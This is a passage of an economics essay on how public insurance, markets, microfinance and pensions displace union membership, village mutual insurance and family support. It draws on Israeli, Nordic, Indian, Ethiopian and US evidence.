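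The decline was still very large, and its extent was close to what one could have predicted from a survey done before the reform. Mundlak's *Organizing Matters* (2020) cites research published in 1984 in which about 28 per cent of members said they had joined for ideological reasons or to have a union represent them. If between two-thirds and four-fifths of employees were members at the time, they made up 19 to 22 per cent of all employees. Union density eventually fell to 23 per cent.

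The timing is harder to explain. People who belonged only for the health fund could have left in 1995, yet union density fell by about as much between 2000 and 2012 as it had during the 1990s. Some of the later decline may be a delayed effect of the law, if older employees kept paying out of habit while young people starting work had no reason to join. But over a delay of seventeen years, many other causes could have contributed.

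Several causes of the decline were already at work before 1995. Rival health funds had been recruiting young, healthy customers, and Shalev noticed that Histadrut membership was suffering most among new cohorts. The federation had lost control of its bank after a financial crisis in 1983, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The federation owed about a billion dollars, and Ramon responded by selling its companies and dismissing more than half of its staff. At about the same time, employees stopped needing a collective agreement to save for a pension. *Labor welfare in Israel* blames the unions' decline on economic liberalisation and the end of the Labor movement's political dominance.

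The Histadrut's debts may be a weaker rival explanation for its loss of members than they seem. Helm reported that cheap health insurance had sustained the organisation as its debts grew and its reputation fell. Without the insurance, members might have left years earlier.

Mundlak's figures for other countries give a rough idea of how far Israeli union density might have fallen without the health law. Between 1990 and 2013 density fell by about two-fifths in Austria and Germany and by more than a quarter in the Netherlands, none of which had tied health care to union membership. In Israel it fell by more than three-fifths. At the Austrian rate, Israeli density would have ended up at about 37 per cent instead of 24. The countries differ too much for this to be a proper estimate, but it suggests that the health law caused some, but not all, of the decline.

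### Finland's Ghent system

Fewer things changed at once in Finland than in Israel, and researchers there had much better data. Finland's unemployment insurance follows the Ghent system, in which unions run the insurance funds, the state subsidises them, and employees choose whether to join. Like Britain with its approved societies, the Finnish state works through members' associations, but it doesn't compel anyone to insure.

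The subsidy is generous. *New trajectories of unionization in the Nordic Ghent countries* (Høgedahl and Kongshøj, 2017) reports that members' fees cover only about 5 per cent of the benefits the Finnish funds pay, although employees also contribute through a special tax. Most fund members who lose their jobs can claim more than half of their former pay. Unemployed people outside the funds get a basic state allowance, which averaged €703 a month in 2016.

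Finns could always legally join a union's fund without joining the union. In practice, people generally joined both, according to Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund 'undermining unions'* (2005), and several surveys found that the insurance was one of the main reasons people joined unions.

A collective agreement usually covers everyone in a workplace or industry, so an employee can enjoy the higher pay without joining the union and paying dues. If too many employees do this, the union lacks the money and support to win the higher pay. The insurance eased this basic problem by giving each employee a private reason to join, whatever he thought of wage bargaining.

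In 1992, during a severe recession, the Finnish government approved an independent fund called YTK (Yleinen työttömyyskassa, or General Unemployment Fund). Shin and Böckerman (2019), in *Precarious workers' choices about unemployment insurance membership after the Ghent system reform*, say the government wanted to help temporary workers and others who found it hard to join a union. YTK pays the same benefit on the same terms as the union funds. In 2017 it charged €118 a year, while most unions charged between 1 and 2 per cent of gross pay, including the fund's fee. Someone earning €35,000 in a union that charged 1.5 per cent paid €525 a year, and would have saved about €400 of that by switching to YTK.

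### What YTK did to the unions

Böckerman and Uusitalo (2005), in *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, studied individual workers during the 1990s. Union density fell by more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. Changes in the workforce and the labour market, such as the growth of jobs where unions had always been weak, explained about a quarter of the fall. Böckerman and Uusitalo concluded that YTK was the main reason for the rest.

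Høgedahl and Kongshøj cite the same two researchers for the claim that YTK explained about 75 per cent of the decline. Since this share and the quarter due to other changes add up to the whole decline, the 75 per cent may be what remained after the measurable causes were subtracted. If so, it would also include the effect of anything the researchers could not measure, such as a general loss of interest in unions.

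Eurofound provides more direct evidence that YTK mattered, reporting that about half of the people who joined it in the 1990s came straight from a union. Some people moved the other way, and total union membership hardly changed over the decade. Union density fell largely because employment grew and many of the new employees never joined a union. YTK therefore hurt the unions at least as much by taking potential recruits as by taking members.

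This fits Böckerman and Uusitalo's finding that the decline came from people born after the early 1960s, who were less inclined to join. These people were at most about thirty when YTK opened, and many were choosing an unemployment fund for the first time. But they might also have cared less about unions than their parents did, and the pattern by age fits both explanations.

One survey series shows a recovery in union density that seems to contradict the whole account, though later research makes the recovery doubtful. The Finnish labour ministry's annual survey of employees put density at 85 per cent in 1993, 79 per cent in 2000 and 83 per cent in both 2001 and 2004, which would mean that most of the loss was temporary. Eurofound attributes the recovery to the end of the technology boom, when people again worried about losing their jobs. If the recovery was real, this would be further evidence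 that people joined unions for the insurance.

Shin and Böckerman used a much larger survey, with about 8,900 people a year from 2000 to 2012. About three-quarters of employees belonged to a union in 2000 and about two-thirds by the end of the period. Over the same years the share with unemployment insurance stayed at around 85 per cent, while the share in YTK rose from about 7 per cent to 17. More Finns were insuring themselves without a union, and the shift was faster than in the 1990s.

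The losses were concentrated in the blue-collar and ordinary white-collar unions. Price was not the only factor, because the share of employees in unions for highly educated professionals nearly doubled between the early 1990s and 2012, though their members could also have saved money by switching to YTK. Professionals may have valued the other things a union offered, and there were also more professional jobs.

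YTK did less for the people the government had said it would help. Temporary workers who took out insurance tended to prefer YTK, but temporary workers as a whole remained less likely than permanent staff to be insured. Part-timers also remained less likely to be insured, and many of them earned so little that insurance would have paid them only slightly more than the basic allowance.

More recent figures suggest that the trend has continued. A government study reported by The Nomad Today found that just over half of male employees and two-thirds of female employees belonged to a union in 2017. In a 2025 survey of about 1,100 people by Suomen Yrittäjät (2025), a federation of small businesses, 56 per cent belonged to a union and 22 per cent only to an unemployment fund. The sample included some self-employed and unemployed people, so the results are not strictly comparable with the earlier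 figures. Suomen Yrittäjät (2026) reports that 72 per cent of employed Finns belonged to an unemployment fund in June 2026, and that YTK had a third of all fund members.

### When the insurance itself got dearer

Sweden had a similar system but reformed it differently. An independent fund, Alfa-kassan, opened in 1998 and attracted few people. The larger change came in 2007, when the government sharply raised unemployment insurance fees, most of all in trades with high unemployment. It also ended the tax deductions for fund fees and union dues, and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed.

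Fund membership fell steeply between 2006 and 2009, and union membership fell with it. Alfa-kassan still had less than 6 per cent of all fund members in 2016, so most of those who left had not switched to a cheaper fund. Høgedahl and Kongshøj call this a "dual exit" from insurance and unions. In Finland, by contrast, total fund membership fell only from 75 to 73 per cent of the labour force between 2004 and 2014, while membership of the union-run funds fell from 66 to 60 per cent.

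Both reforms cost the unions members, but the Swedish one also left many workers without insurance. By 2012 fewer than 30 per cent of unemployed Swedes received insurance benefits, down from at least 70 per cent before the 2000s. Bandau (2017) argues that right-wing governments deliberately eroded the Ghent system. A government that wants weaker unions can therefore make the benefit available elsewhere or make it worse.

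Kjellberg and Nergaard (2022) find in *Union Density in Norway and Sweden* that Swedish white-collar unions limited their membership losses by offering top-up insurance for lost income, and did so more successfully than blue-collar unions. The Foresters had similarly sold top-ups to state insurance. But Kjellberg and Nergaard think changes in insurance cannot fully explain the decline in union density, because blue-collar density fell in Norway too.

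Norway is the nearest thing to a control group because it has had compulsory state unemployment insurance since 1938, so its unions had no insurance role to lose. Høgedahl and Kongshøj report that Norway's overall union density had stayed at around 55 per cent for fifteen years, while Swedish, Danish and Finnish density declined. Social changes common to the whole region are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline. Norway also shows that unions can keep about half of all employees as members without providing unemployment insurance.

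Kjellberg (2025), in *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries*, reaches a similar conclusion for a period of 25 to 30 years. Density fell considerably in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, stayed fairly stable in Norway and did not change in Iceland. He considers the weakening of the Ghent systems the main cause of the declines. A 2024 conference presentation with the same title puts density at about 90 per cent in Iceland and between 50 and 70 per cent in the other Nordic countries. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 15 per cent in 2024.

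### Nominal members and bargaining power

Someone who joins a union only for insurance may never vote in its elections and may be unwilling to strike. If most of those who left were members of this kind, the unions might have lost little power even though they lost much of their membership.

The usual check is to compare union density with coverage, the share of employees whose pay and conditions a collective agreement sets. Mundlak gives both figures for four countries.

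| | Density 1990 | Density 2013 | Coverage 1994 | Coverage 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 47% | 27% | 98% | 98% |
| Germany | 31% | 18% | 80% | 58% |
| Israel | 65% | 24% | under 80% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 18% | 82% | 85% |

Coverage held up better than membership in all four. Finland looks similar, since Shin and Böckerman cite coverage of about 90 per cent there in 2014, after two decades of falling union density.

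Israel's coverage is disputed, however. A 2017 OECD country profile put it at only 20 to 30 per cent in 2015, and Davar, a newspaper with links to the Histadrut, has since reported an estimate of roughly 30 per cent. Three years of decline can't explain the gap between 50 and 30 per cent, so the sources are probably counting different things. If the lower figures are right, the Histadrut's bargaining shrank almost as much as its membership, and it is less reassuring to explain the fall in membership by the departure of nominal members.

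Even high coverage is weak evidence of union power, because it depends heavily on employers and the law. Nearly all Austrian employees are covered because their employers must belong to the chamber that negotiates agreements. Dutch ministers routinely extend agreements to firms that never signed them. Mundlak points out that France and the United States both have few union members, but collective agreements cover about 95 per cent of French employees and few American ones. A union with this kind of legal support could lose most of its members and still sign agreements for the same number of people, perhaps on worse terms. The pay and conditions in those agreements would be a better test of its power than the number of people they cover.

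Membership figures can also overstate unions' bargaining strength, as Danish statistics do when they count members of "alternative" unions. These cheap unions, which have their own unemployment funds, grew quickly after Denmark let funds recruit outside their traditional trades in 2002. They offer insurance and individual services but sign few or no collective agreements.

Mundlak interviewed union officials in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands in 2014, and drew on long contact with organisers in Israel, to find out why unions wanted members when the law let them bargain without many. Money was one reason, although the officials were reluctant to stress it. Nominal members had been valuable financially because their dues were worth as much as those of committed members. Officials also said that employers know how many workers a union can mobilise and bargain accordingly.

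Their other main reason was political. When a government extends an agreement to firms that never signed it, or consults unions about a new law, it needs some grounds for treating them as representatives of workers. A union with few members is easier to ignore, and even a nominal member adds to the total it can quote to a minister. In 2003 the Dutch government reformed pensions over the objections of the large unions, which some officials took as a warning. Most of these people worked on recruitment, so they had reason to think that members mattered, but their argument is plausible.

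### Recruiting without the health fund

The Histadrut tried to recruit workers at individual firms in the late 1990s and mostly failed. It had little practice, because for decades people had come to it for health care. Mundlak argues that unions with strong state backing had neglected to consider what workers wanted from them.

A small rival, Koach La-Ovdim (Power to the Workers), began organising workplaces from the bottom up in 2007, and the Histadrut set up its own organising department two years later. An Israeli union can negotiate with a single employer only if it has more members there than any other union and has enrolled at least a third of the employees the agreement would cover. Organisers therefore had to persuade people who worked together that they needed a union. They succeeded at mobile phone companies, insurers, banks and bus companies, with some help from a 2012 court ruling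 that barred employers from giving their views on a unionisation drive.

The Bank of Israel found that the long decline in union density stopped in about 2012 and that density had reached roughly a quarter of employees by 2018. It used tax records of the fees that employers deduct from wages, which are more reliable than small surveys. But the records include fees from non-members covered by collective agreements, so actual membership was lower. The later survey-based estimate in Davar is 870,000 members, or 21 per cent of the workforce.

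The recovery was small. Union density in the business sector rose by about one percentage point between 2014 and 2018, and by about five points in communications, transport and finance. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Unlikely unionists* counted only several thousand union members among more than 300,000 workers in Israel's information technology industry. Israeli unions took more than a decade after losing the health fund to learn to recruit people who wanted a union, and they replaced very few of the members the fund had brought them.

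## Why an outside option can break mutual promises: the theory and the evidence from Indian villages

Histadrut members owed the health fund only their dues, so Israelis who left after 1995 broke no promise. In poor farming villages, people often have no fund and insure one another through mutual promises. A household with a good harvest helps a neighbour whose crop has failed, and expects the same in return some other year. No court will enforce this bargain, so it lasts only while each household prefers keeping it to breaking it. That depends partly on the household's outside option, which is what it can get if it leaves or breaks the arrangement. Economists have used this idea to explain how a bank, a market or a government can end mutual aid without forbidding it, sometimes leaving people worse off.

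### The enforcement condition

Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, modelled two self-interested households with uncertain incomes who deal with each other repeatedly. They worked out the best sharing arrangement that both households would keep up voluntarily. The household having the better year is the one tempted to break it, because it has to give something away. It will pay only if the future value of the arrangement is at least as large as what it would gain today by keeping everything:

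u(*y*) − u(*c*) ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (*S* − *A*)

Here *u* is the utility a household gets from what it consumes, *y* is the lucky household's income, and *c* is what it has left after helping. *S* is a household's average yearly utility if the two share, and *A* is its average if each is on its own. The discount factor δ is the weight a household gives to next year compared with this year. The condition assumes a household that refuses to help never receives help again.

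Suppose a coin toss decides two neighbours' harvests each year. The winner gets 12 sacks of grain and the loser gets 4, and grain does not keep until the next year. Utility is the square root of the number of sacks eaten, so an extra sack is worth more to a hungry household. The discount factor δ, which is the weight each year gets relative to the year before, is 0.9, so all future years together count nine times as much as the current year.

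A household that never shares has an average utility of (√12 + √4)/2, or 2.732. If the neighbours always split the grain equally, each eats 8 sacks and gets √8, or 2.828. Sharing is worth about 0.096 a year to each of them, or 0.87 over the whole future. A winner who kept all 12 sacks would gain √12 − √8, or 0.64, this year, which is less than the future gain from sharing, so he shares.

He would not give up the full four sacks if his discount factor were below about 0.87. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the two households will keep living near each other, so these promises are harder to keep where people often move.

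Danger has the opposite effect, because it makes an arrangement more valuable. Fafchamps (1992) observes that mutual help is common in societies where survival is precarious, and that wars and natural disasters revive it even in rich countries. He quotes the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard: "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." Beito makes much the same point when he describes mutual aid as a creature of necessity.

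Flexible arrangements can support more sharing than a fixed rule. Albarran and Attanasio (2003), in *Empirical implications of limited commitment*, describe the best self-enforcing bargain as halfway between insurance and debt. A household that has received help from a neighbour for several years may have to repay some of that help, even in a year when it is the poorer of the two. But if the neighbour has such a good year that he is tempted to leave, the bargain has to change to keep him in, and past debts no longer count.

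### A public scheme that ends private sharing

Now suppose a government takes 3 sacks from the winner each year and gives them to the loser, leaving them with 9 and 7. The winner would have to give only one more sack to make them equal, and keeping that sack gains him √9 − √8, or 0.17. But a household on its own now has an average utility of 2.823, so sharing adds less than 0.006 a year, or 0.05 over the whole future. The winner therefore keeps the sack, because he gains more from it now than he would from future sharing.

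A smaller gift would not keep the arrangement going. Giving a tenth of a sack lowers the winner's utility by 0.017 and brings him future help worth only 0.010. All private sharing therefore ends, and expected utility falls from 2.828 to 2.823.

The table shows the result for schemes of different sizes if the winner gives the same amount every year. For comparison, the first row assumes that nobody helps.

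| Sacks the government moves | Incomes after the scheme | Largest gift the winner will make | Sacks eaten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 12 and 4 | 0 | 12 and 4 | 2.732 |
| 0 | 12 and 4 | 4 | 8 and 8 | 2.828 |
| 2 | 10 and 6 | 0.8 | 9.2 and 6.8 | 2.821 |
| 3 | 9 and 7 | 0 | 9 and 7 | 2.823 |
| 4 | 8 and 8 | None needed | 8 and 8 | 2.828 |

The loss is small. Under the three-sack scheme, the neighbours are as well off as if each were guaranteed 7.97 sacks every year, compared with 8 when they shared and 7.46 if they had no help at all. A government that insured them fully, by moving 4 sacks, would remove the loss.

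These figures count only the grain. They leave out that the neighbours have stopped relying on each other, which could matter a great deal if the government later abolished its scheme. Incomes would return to 12 and 4, and equal sharing would again satisfy the enforcement condition, but each neighbour would share only if he expected the other to do so. Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024), in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, note that no mutual insurance is always a possible outcome in their model. Until the neighbours trusted each other again, they would be at 2.732, much worse off than before the government stepped in.

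*Consumption smoothing in island economies* (Attanasio and Ríos-Rull, 2000) showed that compulsory public insurance can make people either better or worse off when they cannot enforce their private promises. The insurance covers shocks, such as droughts, that neighbours cannot protect one another against because they hit everyone at once. But it also makes life safer for a household that has broken its promises. In one simulation in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Shielding the Poor* (2001), such a scheme reduced private transfers by 20 per cent and lowered average welfare, but in another version it raised welfare.

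*Public versus Private Risk Sharing* (2010) is closer to the example of the two neighbours because it deals with redistributive income tax. It concludes that the effect of the tax depends on why private insurance is incomplete. The tax generally helps if some kinds of insurance are unavailable, but it can reduce the total amount of insurance people have if they cannot fully enforce their private insurance.

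Private help can fall after a government scheme begins even if nobody breaks a promise, because people who help each other out of affection would also give less to a neighbour who now needs less. Albarran and Attanasio therefore tested a narrower prediction in *Limited commitment and crowding out of private transfers* and found that public cash in Mexican villages displaced more private help where incomes varied less. This fits the example, in which neighbours with 9 and 7 sacks have too little to gain from each other to keep sharing.

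Private help can also be poor insurance even where it works. Chetty and Looney (2005), in *Consumption Smoothing and the Welfare Consequences of Social Insurance in Developing Economies*, point out that many poor households keep their consumption steady by inefficient means. A public scheme may benefit these households even if it hardly changes how much they consume.

### Markets and reciprocal exchange

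The government in the example decides how good the outside option is. *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton 1996) models an outside option whose value depends on how many other people use it.

Everyone in the model makes one kind of good and wants different goods at different times. Some people trade in pairs. Each makes his good when his partner wants it, unless that would take too much effort, and expects the same in return. Partners do not have to search for each other, but each can get only what the other makes. Everyone else uses a market, where money can buy any good but buyers must spend time looking for a seller.

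Buyers and sellers find each other faster when a larger share of people use the market. This makes reciprocal promises harder to enforce. Someone who cheats his partner loses the relationship and has to turn to the market, and the better the market works, the milder that punishment is. Partners therefore do less for each other as the market grows, and once it passes a critical size they do nothing.

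Kranton then lets each new generation choose whichever form of exchange gave people more in the previous period. Either form can take over and then sustain itself, depending on how many people start in the market. Suppose the critical market share is 40 per cent. If 45 per cent of people start in the market, newcomers will join them, the market will improve, and eventually everyone will use it. If 35 per cent start there, newcomers will choose partners instead and the market will disappear.

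Reciprocity or the market can prevail even when the other would be more efficient, because newcomers respond to how well each works at the moment and ignore how their choice affects everyone else. Reciprocity is more efficient when most goods are good substitutes, because a partner's goods will usually meet the need, while the market is more efficient when people need particular things. Once the market is above its critical size, nobody can rely on a partner's promise, even if reciprocity would be better for everyone. A newcomer then does best by joining the market, which makes promises still harder to enforce. Likewise, a market that would be better for everyone can fail because too few people use it.

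Kranton's example of a market destroying reciprocity is the !Kung, who lived by hunting and gathering in the Kalahari desert. She relies on a 1990 account by John Yellen. Families were expected to take in visiting relatives, and hunters shared the meat of large animals with other households. People also gave gift partners things such as knives and iron spears at irregular intervals, so that one partner was always in the other's debt. Huts faced the centre of the village and the hearths were outside, so neighbours could see what everyone had to eat.

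After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with the !Kung, they could buy goods they had never had before. They began to hoard possessions and relied less on gifts. They stopped facing their huts towards the centre of the camp and moved their hearths indoors. Kranton suggests that the market weakened the punishment for refusing to share and offered goods that no gift partner could supply.

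The example fits her theory, but it is not a strong test. The !Kung also took up farming after meeting farming communities, which could have changed how they shared food even without new shops. Yellen thought they might have sought privacy partly because they were ashamed of not sharing, and the model does not include shame.

Kranton uses Cairo as an example of reciprocity holding back a market. She cites research by Diane Singerman on people who used personal connections to get jobs, credit and subsidised goods. When a local cooperative's laundry soap went to people with connections, others found none left. This gave them more reason to build their own connections, although many complained about corruption.

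Balmaceda (2024), in *Market and Non-Market Exchange and Market-Supporting Institutions*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about markets. People in his model can use market and reciprocal exchange at once, but have to pay a fixed cost to enter the market. The poorest stay out of the market and lose nothing. The richest can afford as much of both as they like. People in between spend less on reciprocal exchange but are still better off, because they value what they buy more than what they give up.

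The two models differ mainly in whether one person's use of the market harms others. In Balmaceda's model, the market works equally well however many people use it, and using it does not damage other people's relationships. In Kranton's, using the market makes other people's promises harder to enforce. If Kranton's model is closer to reality, people who never use an outside provider could still lose ties when one arrives.

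### Microfinance in Karnataka and Hyderabad

*Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the arrival of microfinance, small loans to poor households, caused such losses in two parts of southern India. A household that can borrow from a lender has less need to borrow from its neighbours. It may also have less cash to lend them, because it has to make weekly repayments.

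In 2006 a microfinance lender planned to enter 75 villages in Karnataka. Researchers surveyed the villages before the lender arrived and again in 2012. Villagers named the people they visited, borrowed from, lent to, asked for advice and prayed with, among other relationships. By 2010 the lender had reached 43 of the villages, and then a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. The other 32 villages served as a comparison.

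The chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11 per cent in the villages with microfinance, relative to the comparison villages (p = 0.077). Only 18.5 per cent of households in the microfinance villages had borrowed, so nearly half of all ties involving a borrower would have had to disappear to account for the whole decline. Banerjee and colleagues considered that implausible, so they looked at ties between households that were unlikely to borrow.

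Microfinance was not available in the comparison villages, so the researchers used a machine-learning model to predict which households in every village would borrow if they could. Among pairs of unlikely borrowers with a tie in 2006, 48 per cent in the comparison villages still had it in 2012. The figure was about six percentage points lower in the villages with microfinance (p = 0.002).

Ties between two likely borrowers seemed to last better, but this difference became much less certain after the researchers controlled for other household characteristics. The evidence that unlikely borrowers lost at least as many ties as likely borrowers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lost more. They also lost ties to people they went to for advice, although the lender didn't offer advice.

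The main weakness of the Karnataka study is that the lender chose which villages to enter. Those villages were larger on average, though the researchers allowed for this. Their model also classed 54 per cent of households in the comparison villages as likely borrowers, but only about a third in the villages the lender entered, so the unlikely borrowers in the two sets of villages may have been different kinds of people. A simpler statistical method produced no such imbalance and gave similar results.

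In a randomised trial in Hyderabad, another lender entered 52 of 104 neighbourhoods first and the rest two years later. In 2010 the government of Andhra Pradesh, which then included Hyderabad, halted microcredit lending. By then the early neighbourhoods had received about four years of lending and the late ones about a year and a half. When the researchers measured people's ties in 2012, neither group had access to microcredit.

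Households in the early neighbourhoods had 22 per cent fewer ties (p = 0.062). Pairs of unlikely borrowers again lost ties, and there was no sign that they lost fewer than other pairs. The loss was still visible about two years after the lender left, so people had not quickly resumed their old relationships once they could no longer borrow. Without later surveys, we cannot tell whether they eventually did.

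The two main results are only marginally significant. If microfinance had no effect, a difference as large as the one in Karnataka would turn up by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and economists usually prefer a figure below 5 per cent. But the two studies covered different people and found effects in the same direction. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.03. The researchers had also formed their hypotheses from the Karnataka data before looking at the Hyderabad networks. Together the studies are reasonably good evidence that ties declined, though the size of the decline is uncertain.

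### What the lost ties cost

In Karnataka, microfinance reduced unlikely borrowers' loans from friends by about 560 rupees (p = 0.089) and their loans from self-help groups, in which women pool money and lend it to one another, by about 840 rupees (p = 0.029). In the comparison villages, unlikely borrowers had average loans of about 1,150 rupees from friends and 1,920 rupees from these groups. In Hyderabad, unlikely borrowers also borrowed less from self-help groups, but their borrowing from friends did not change.

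The Hyderabad surveys also recorded income and spending, so the researchers could test how well households coped with a bad year. When an unlikely borrower's income fell by 100 rupees, the household cut its non-food spending by about 6 rupees in the late neighbourhoods and about 13 rupees in the early ones (p = 0.022 for the difference). Likely borrowers coped about equally well in both.

Banerjee and colleagues do not claim that lost ties explain all of this. Borrowers might also have become less willing to pay into a community fund for the poor, though the researchers had no evidence that such a fund existed. Still, the pattern is more troubling than the example of the two neighbours, because both neighbours got the public scheme in place of each other's help, while households unlikely to borrow in Hyderabad became less well insured without getting the loans.

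### The tea-shop model

The enforcement condition can explain why a borrower cuts ties with a neighbour she no longer needs, but not why two non-borrowers cut ties with each other. Losing the borrowers' help would seem to give non-borrowers more reason to keep those ties.

To explain the result, Banerjee and colleagues built a model in which people keep old friends and make new ones by spending time in a shared place, such as a town square or tea shop. They choose how much time to spend there but not whom they meet. The chance that two people meet is proportional to the product of the time each spends there. If everyone spends 6 per cent less time at the tea shop, any two people are about 12 per cent less likely to meet, which is close to the decline in ties in Karnataka.

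In this model, people who can borrow from a lender have less need for friends who might lend them money, so they visit the tea shop less often. That makes the shop less useful to everyone else, who then visit less too. Two non-borrowers can lose touch even though neither wanted to. Non-borrowers who had relied on borrowers more than borrowers relied on them may cut their visits the most. People would have met friends who gave them advice at the tea shop too, so the model also explains why they lost those friends.

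Like Kranton's market, the tea shop becomes more useful as more people use it. In her model, someone who leaves for the market makes it a better alternative, which weakens other people's promises. Someone who stays at home in the tea-shop model makes going out less worthwhile for others.

Some other explanations fit the data less well. In Karnataka, groups of three connected households that were all unlikely to borrow broke up at least as often as groups that included likely borrowers, which makes it less likely that non-borrowers valued each other mainly for their connections to borrowers. Studies of microfinance have also generally found little effect on average incomes or consumption, so it is less likely that microfinance made whole villages rich enough to do without neighbours.

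The evidence for the tea shop mechanism is indirect because the surveys did not measure how much time people spent in shared places. Banerjee and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could be involved. A better test would record who went to markets, temples and tea shops before and after a lender arrived.

### When outside finance strengthens ties

However, Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Feigenberg and others, which found that taking part in microcredit brought members of the same borrowing group closer together. Both findings could be true if borrowers got to know one another better at their meetings while the rest of the neighbourhood drifted apart.

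The Hyderabad data give this some support. Compared with their counterparts in the late neighbourhoods, likely borrowers in the early neighbourhoods reported about 0.5 more non-financial ties (p = 0.045), and unlikely borrowers reported about 0.4 fewer financial ties. But the researchers also estimated the whole network indirectly, by asking people how many households they knew with various characteristics. This estimate showed that ties between likely borrowers had declined too, so it is uncertain whether they gained anything.

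Savings accounts seem less harmful than loans. In a randomised trial in Nepal, people who received accounts were less likely to lose their ties and more likely to form new ones with people who had not received accounts. In Kenya, access to savings accounts increased the money people gave one another. The enforcement condition gives some reason to expect the opposite, because savings improve a household's outside option. But savings also leave people with more to give, and this effect may have been stronger.

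Outside help can also weaken ties for reasons other than making people less dependent on one another. Banerjee and colleagues describe a community development programme that gave villages the equivalent of half a year's per capita income for each household and required residents to choose projects together. Ties declined there too, and the study that reported this attributed it to political manoeuvring and local elites who captured the benefits.

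### Burial societies in Ethiopia

Mutual insurance can also be organised so that members have more to lose by leaving. *Contract Design in Insurance Groups* (Bold and Dercon, 2009) studies 78 burial societies, called iddir, in six Ethiopian villages. Nearly all the surveyed households belonged to at least one iddir, and about two-thirds belonged to two or more. The average iddir had 85 member households and had existed for 18 years. Like the Benwood lodge, these societies had written rules, fines and elected officers. When someone in a member's household died, the iddir paid about 200 birr on average, or 1.2 times an average household's monthly income.

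In 41 of the societies, members paid mainly when someone died, an average of about 3.7 birr each. The other 37 collected about 2.4 birr a month and built up a fund. Their payouts were higher, averaging 277 birr compared with 144.

A fund makes promises easier to enforce because members pay in before anyone knows who will need help. Someone who leaves after a good year loses his claim on the money he has paid in, much as an Oddfellow did if he quit after twenty years. But members also have to trust whoever looks after the money, and Bold and Dercon found that societies with more trust were more likely to have funds. Families in societies with funds kept up their consumption after a death, while families in societies without them had to cut back. Bold and Dercon tried to adjust for differences between the families who joined each kind of society, but those differences could still explain part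 of the gap.

Most villages had at least a dozen iddir, and some had thirty or more, although larger groups would spread risk better. Bold and Dercon think that small groups survive because members of a large one could break away together and insure one another. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) similarly estimates from Indian data that the groups people can sustain are much smaller than a typical village. The outside option can therefore be another mutual group rather than a state or a bank. Young men did something similar when they avoided an ageing lodge and joined a newer one nearby.

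Burial societies already have members, records and procedures for paying claims, so an outside insurer could sell other kinds of cover through them. Bold and Dercon's results concern the insurance members provide for one another, so they do not test this arrangement. But the theory suggests that cover available only through an iddir would give people another reason to belong, as the 1911 scheme did for the Foresters. If the insurer sold the same cover directly to households, they would lose less by leaving the iddir.

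## Pensions, cash transfers and care within the extended family

Relatives find it harder than neighbours do to end an arrangement they no longer need, and many would go on helping even if they expected nothing back. Outside provision can still change what they do for one another, because a family may give an old person a home, money, hands-on care and company, and a pension replaces some of these much better than others. It can replace the money a son sends, pay the rent on a separate house and buy some nursing, but it is a poor substitute for a daughter's visit.

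Before public pensions, families supported many older people. Estimates for 1937 suggest that between two-fifths and a half of Americans aged 65 or over depended on relatives or friends.

### Union Army pensions

Decades before Social Security, the United States paid pensions to Union veterans of the Civil War. In *Displacing the Family*, Costa (1998) used these pensions to test whether old men with more money lived apart from their children. In 1910 about 90 per cent of surviving veterans drew a pension. The average was $171.90 a year, and Costa puts the pensions at roughly 30 per cent of a manufacturing worker's income.

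She looked at how many retired men lived in a household headed by a child or another relative. These men had usually given up running their own homes, and had often moved away from their neighbours. Of the veterans in her records who had moved in with their children since 1900, 53 per cent had changed towns. In 1910, 32 per cent of retired men who were not veterans lived in a relative's household, compared with 20 per cent of retired veterans in her main sample and 14 per cent in a national census sample.

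Veterans might have been healthier or richer than other men, so Costa also compared 361 retired veterans with one another, allowing for age, health, former occupation, property, widowhood and number of children. An extra dollar of pension a month lowered a man's chance of living in a relative's household by 0.75 percentage points. The average pension in this group was about $19 a month, so a 10 per cent larger pension reduced the number of men living with relatives by about 7.7 per cent. She estimates that without any pensions, 36 per cent of the men in her main sample would have lived with relatives, instead of 20 per cent.

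Evidence from Confederate veterans suggests that military service alone didn't make old men more independent. Only southern states paid these veterans pensions, which fewer than 30 per cent received and which averaged $47.24 a year. Among retired men born in the South, 38 per cent of veterans and 36 per cent of other men lived in a relative's household, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those born in the North, 17 per cent of veterans and 30 per cent of other men did.

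The share of retired men living in a relative's household fell from 46 per cent in 1880 to 22 per cent in 1940 and 5 per cent in 1990. More than half of the fall came before Social Security paid its first monthly pensions in 1940, so the programme cannot have started the decline.

Costa calculates that rising incomes could explain up to 86 per cent of the fall between 1910 and 1940, if old people's assets grew as fast as national income per head. She calculates that having fewer surviving children could explain up to 30 per cent. These estimates total 116 per cent, so at least one is too high.

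Her estimates cannot be applied to the period after 1940, because extending them to the present gives nonsensical results. Studies using data from the 1960s onwards mostly found that income had a small effect on whether old people lived alone, though one study of widows found a large effect. *Long-Run Intergenerational Effects of Social Security* (Fetter, Lockwood and Mohnen, 2022) nevertheless cites several studies, including McGarry and Schoeni (2000), as evidence that Social Security displaced shared housing.

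### Grown children who left home

*Patriarchy, Power, and Pay* (Ruggles 2015) traces the change in American families to wage labour, which spread among men in the nineteenth century and among women in the twentieth. A farm needed the whole family's work, so a grown son had a reason to stay and his father had some control over him. Once the son could earn a wage elsewhere, he could leave. On this account, the generations separated mainly because the young had better opportunities, and less because the old grew richer.

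The timing fits this explanation. About two-thirds of white Americans aged 65 or over lived with an adult child in 1850, and the share was falling before most old people had a pension.

Ruggles and Costa largely explain changes in different households, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Costa's census figures for all men aged 65 or over, retired or not, show how much this difference matters.

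| Where men aged 65 or over lived | 1880 | 1940 | 1990 |
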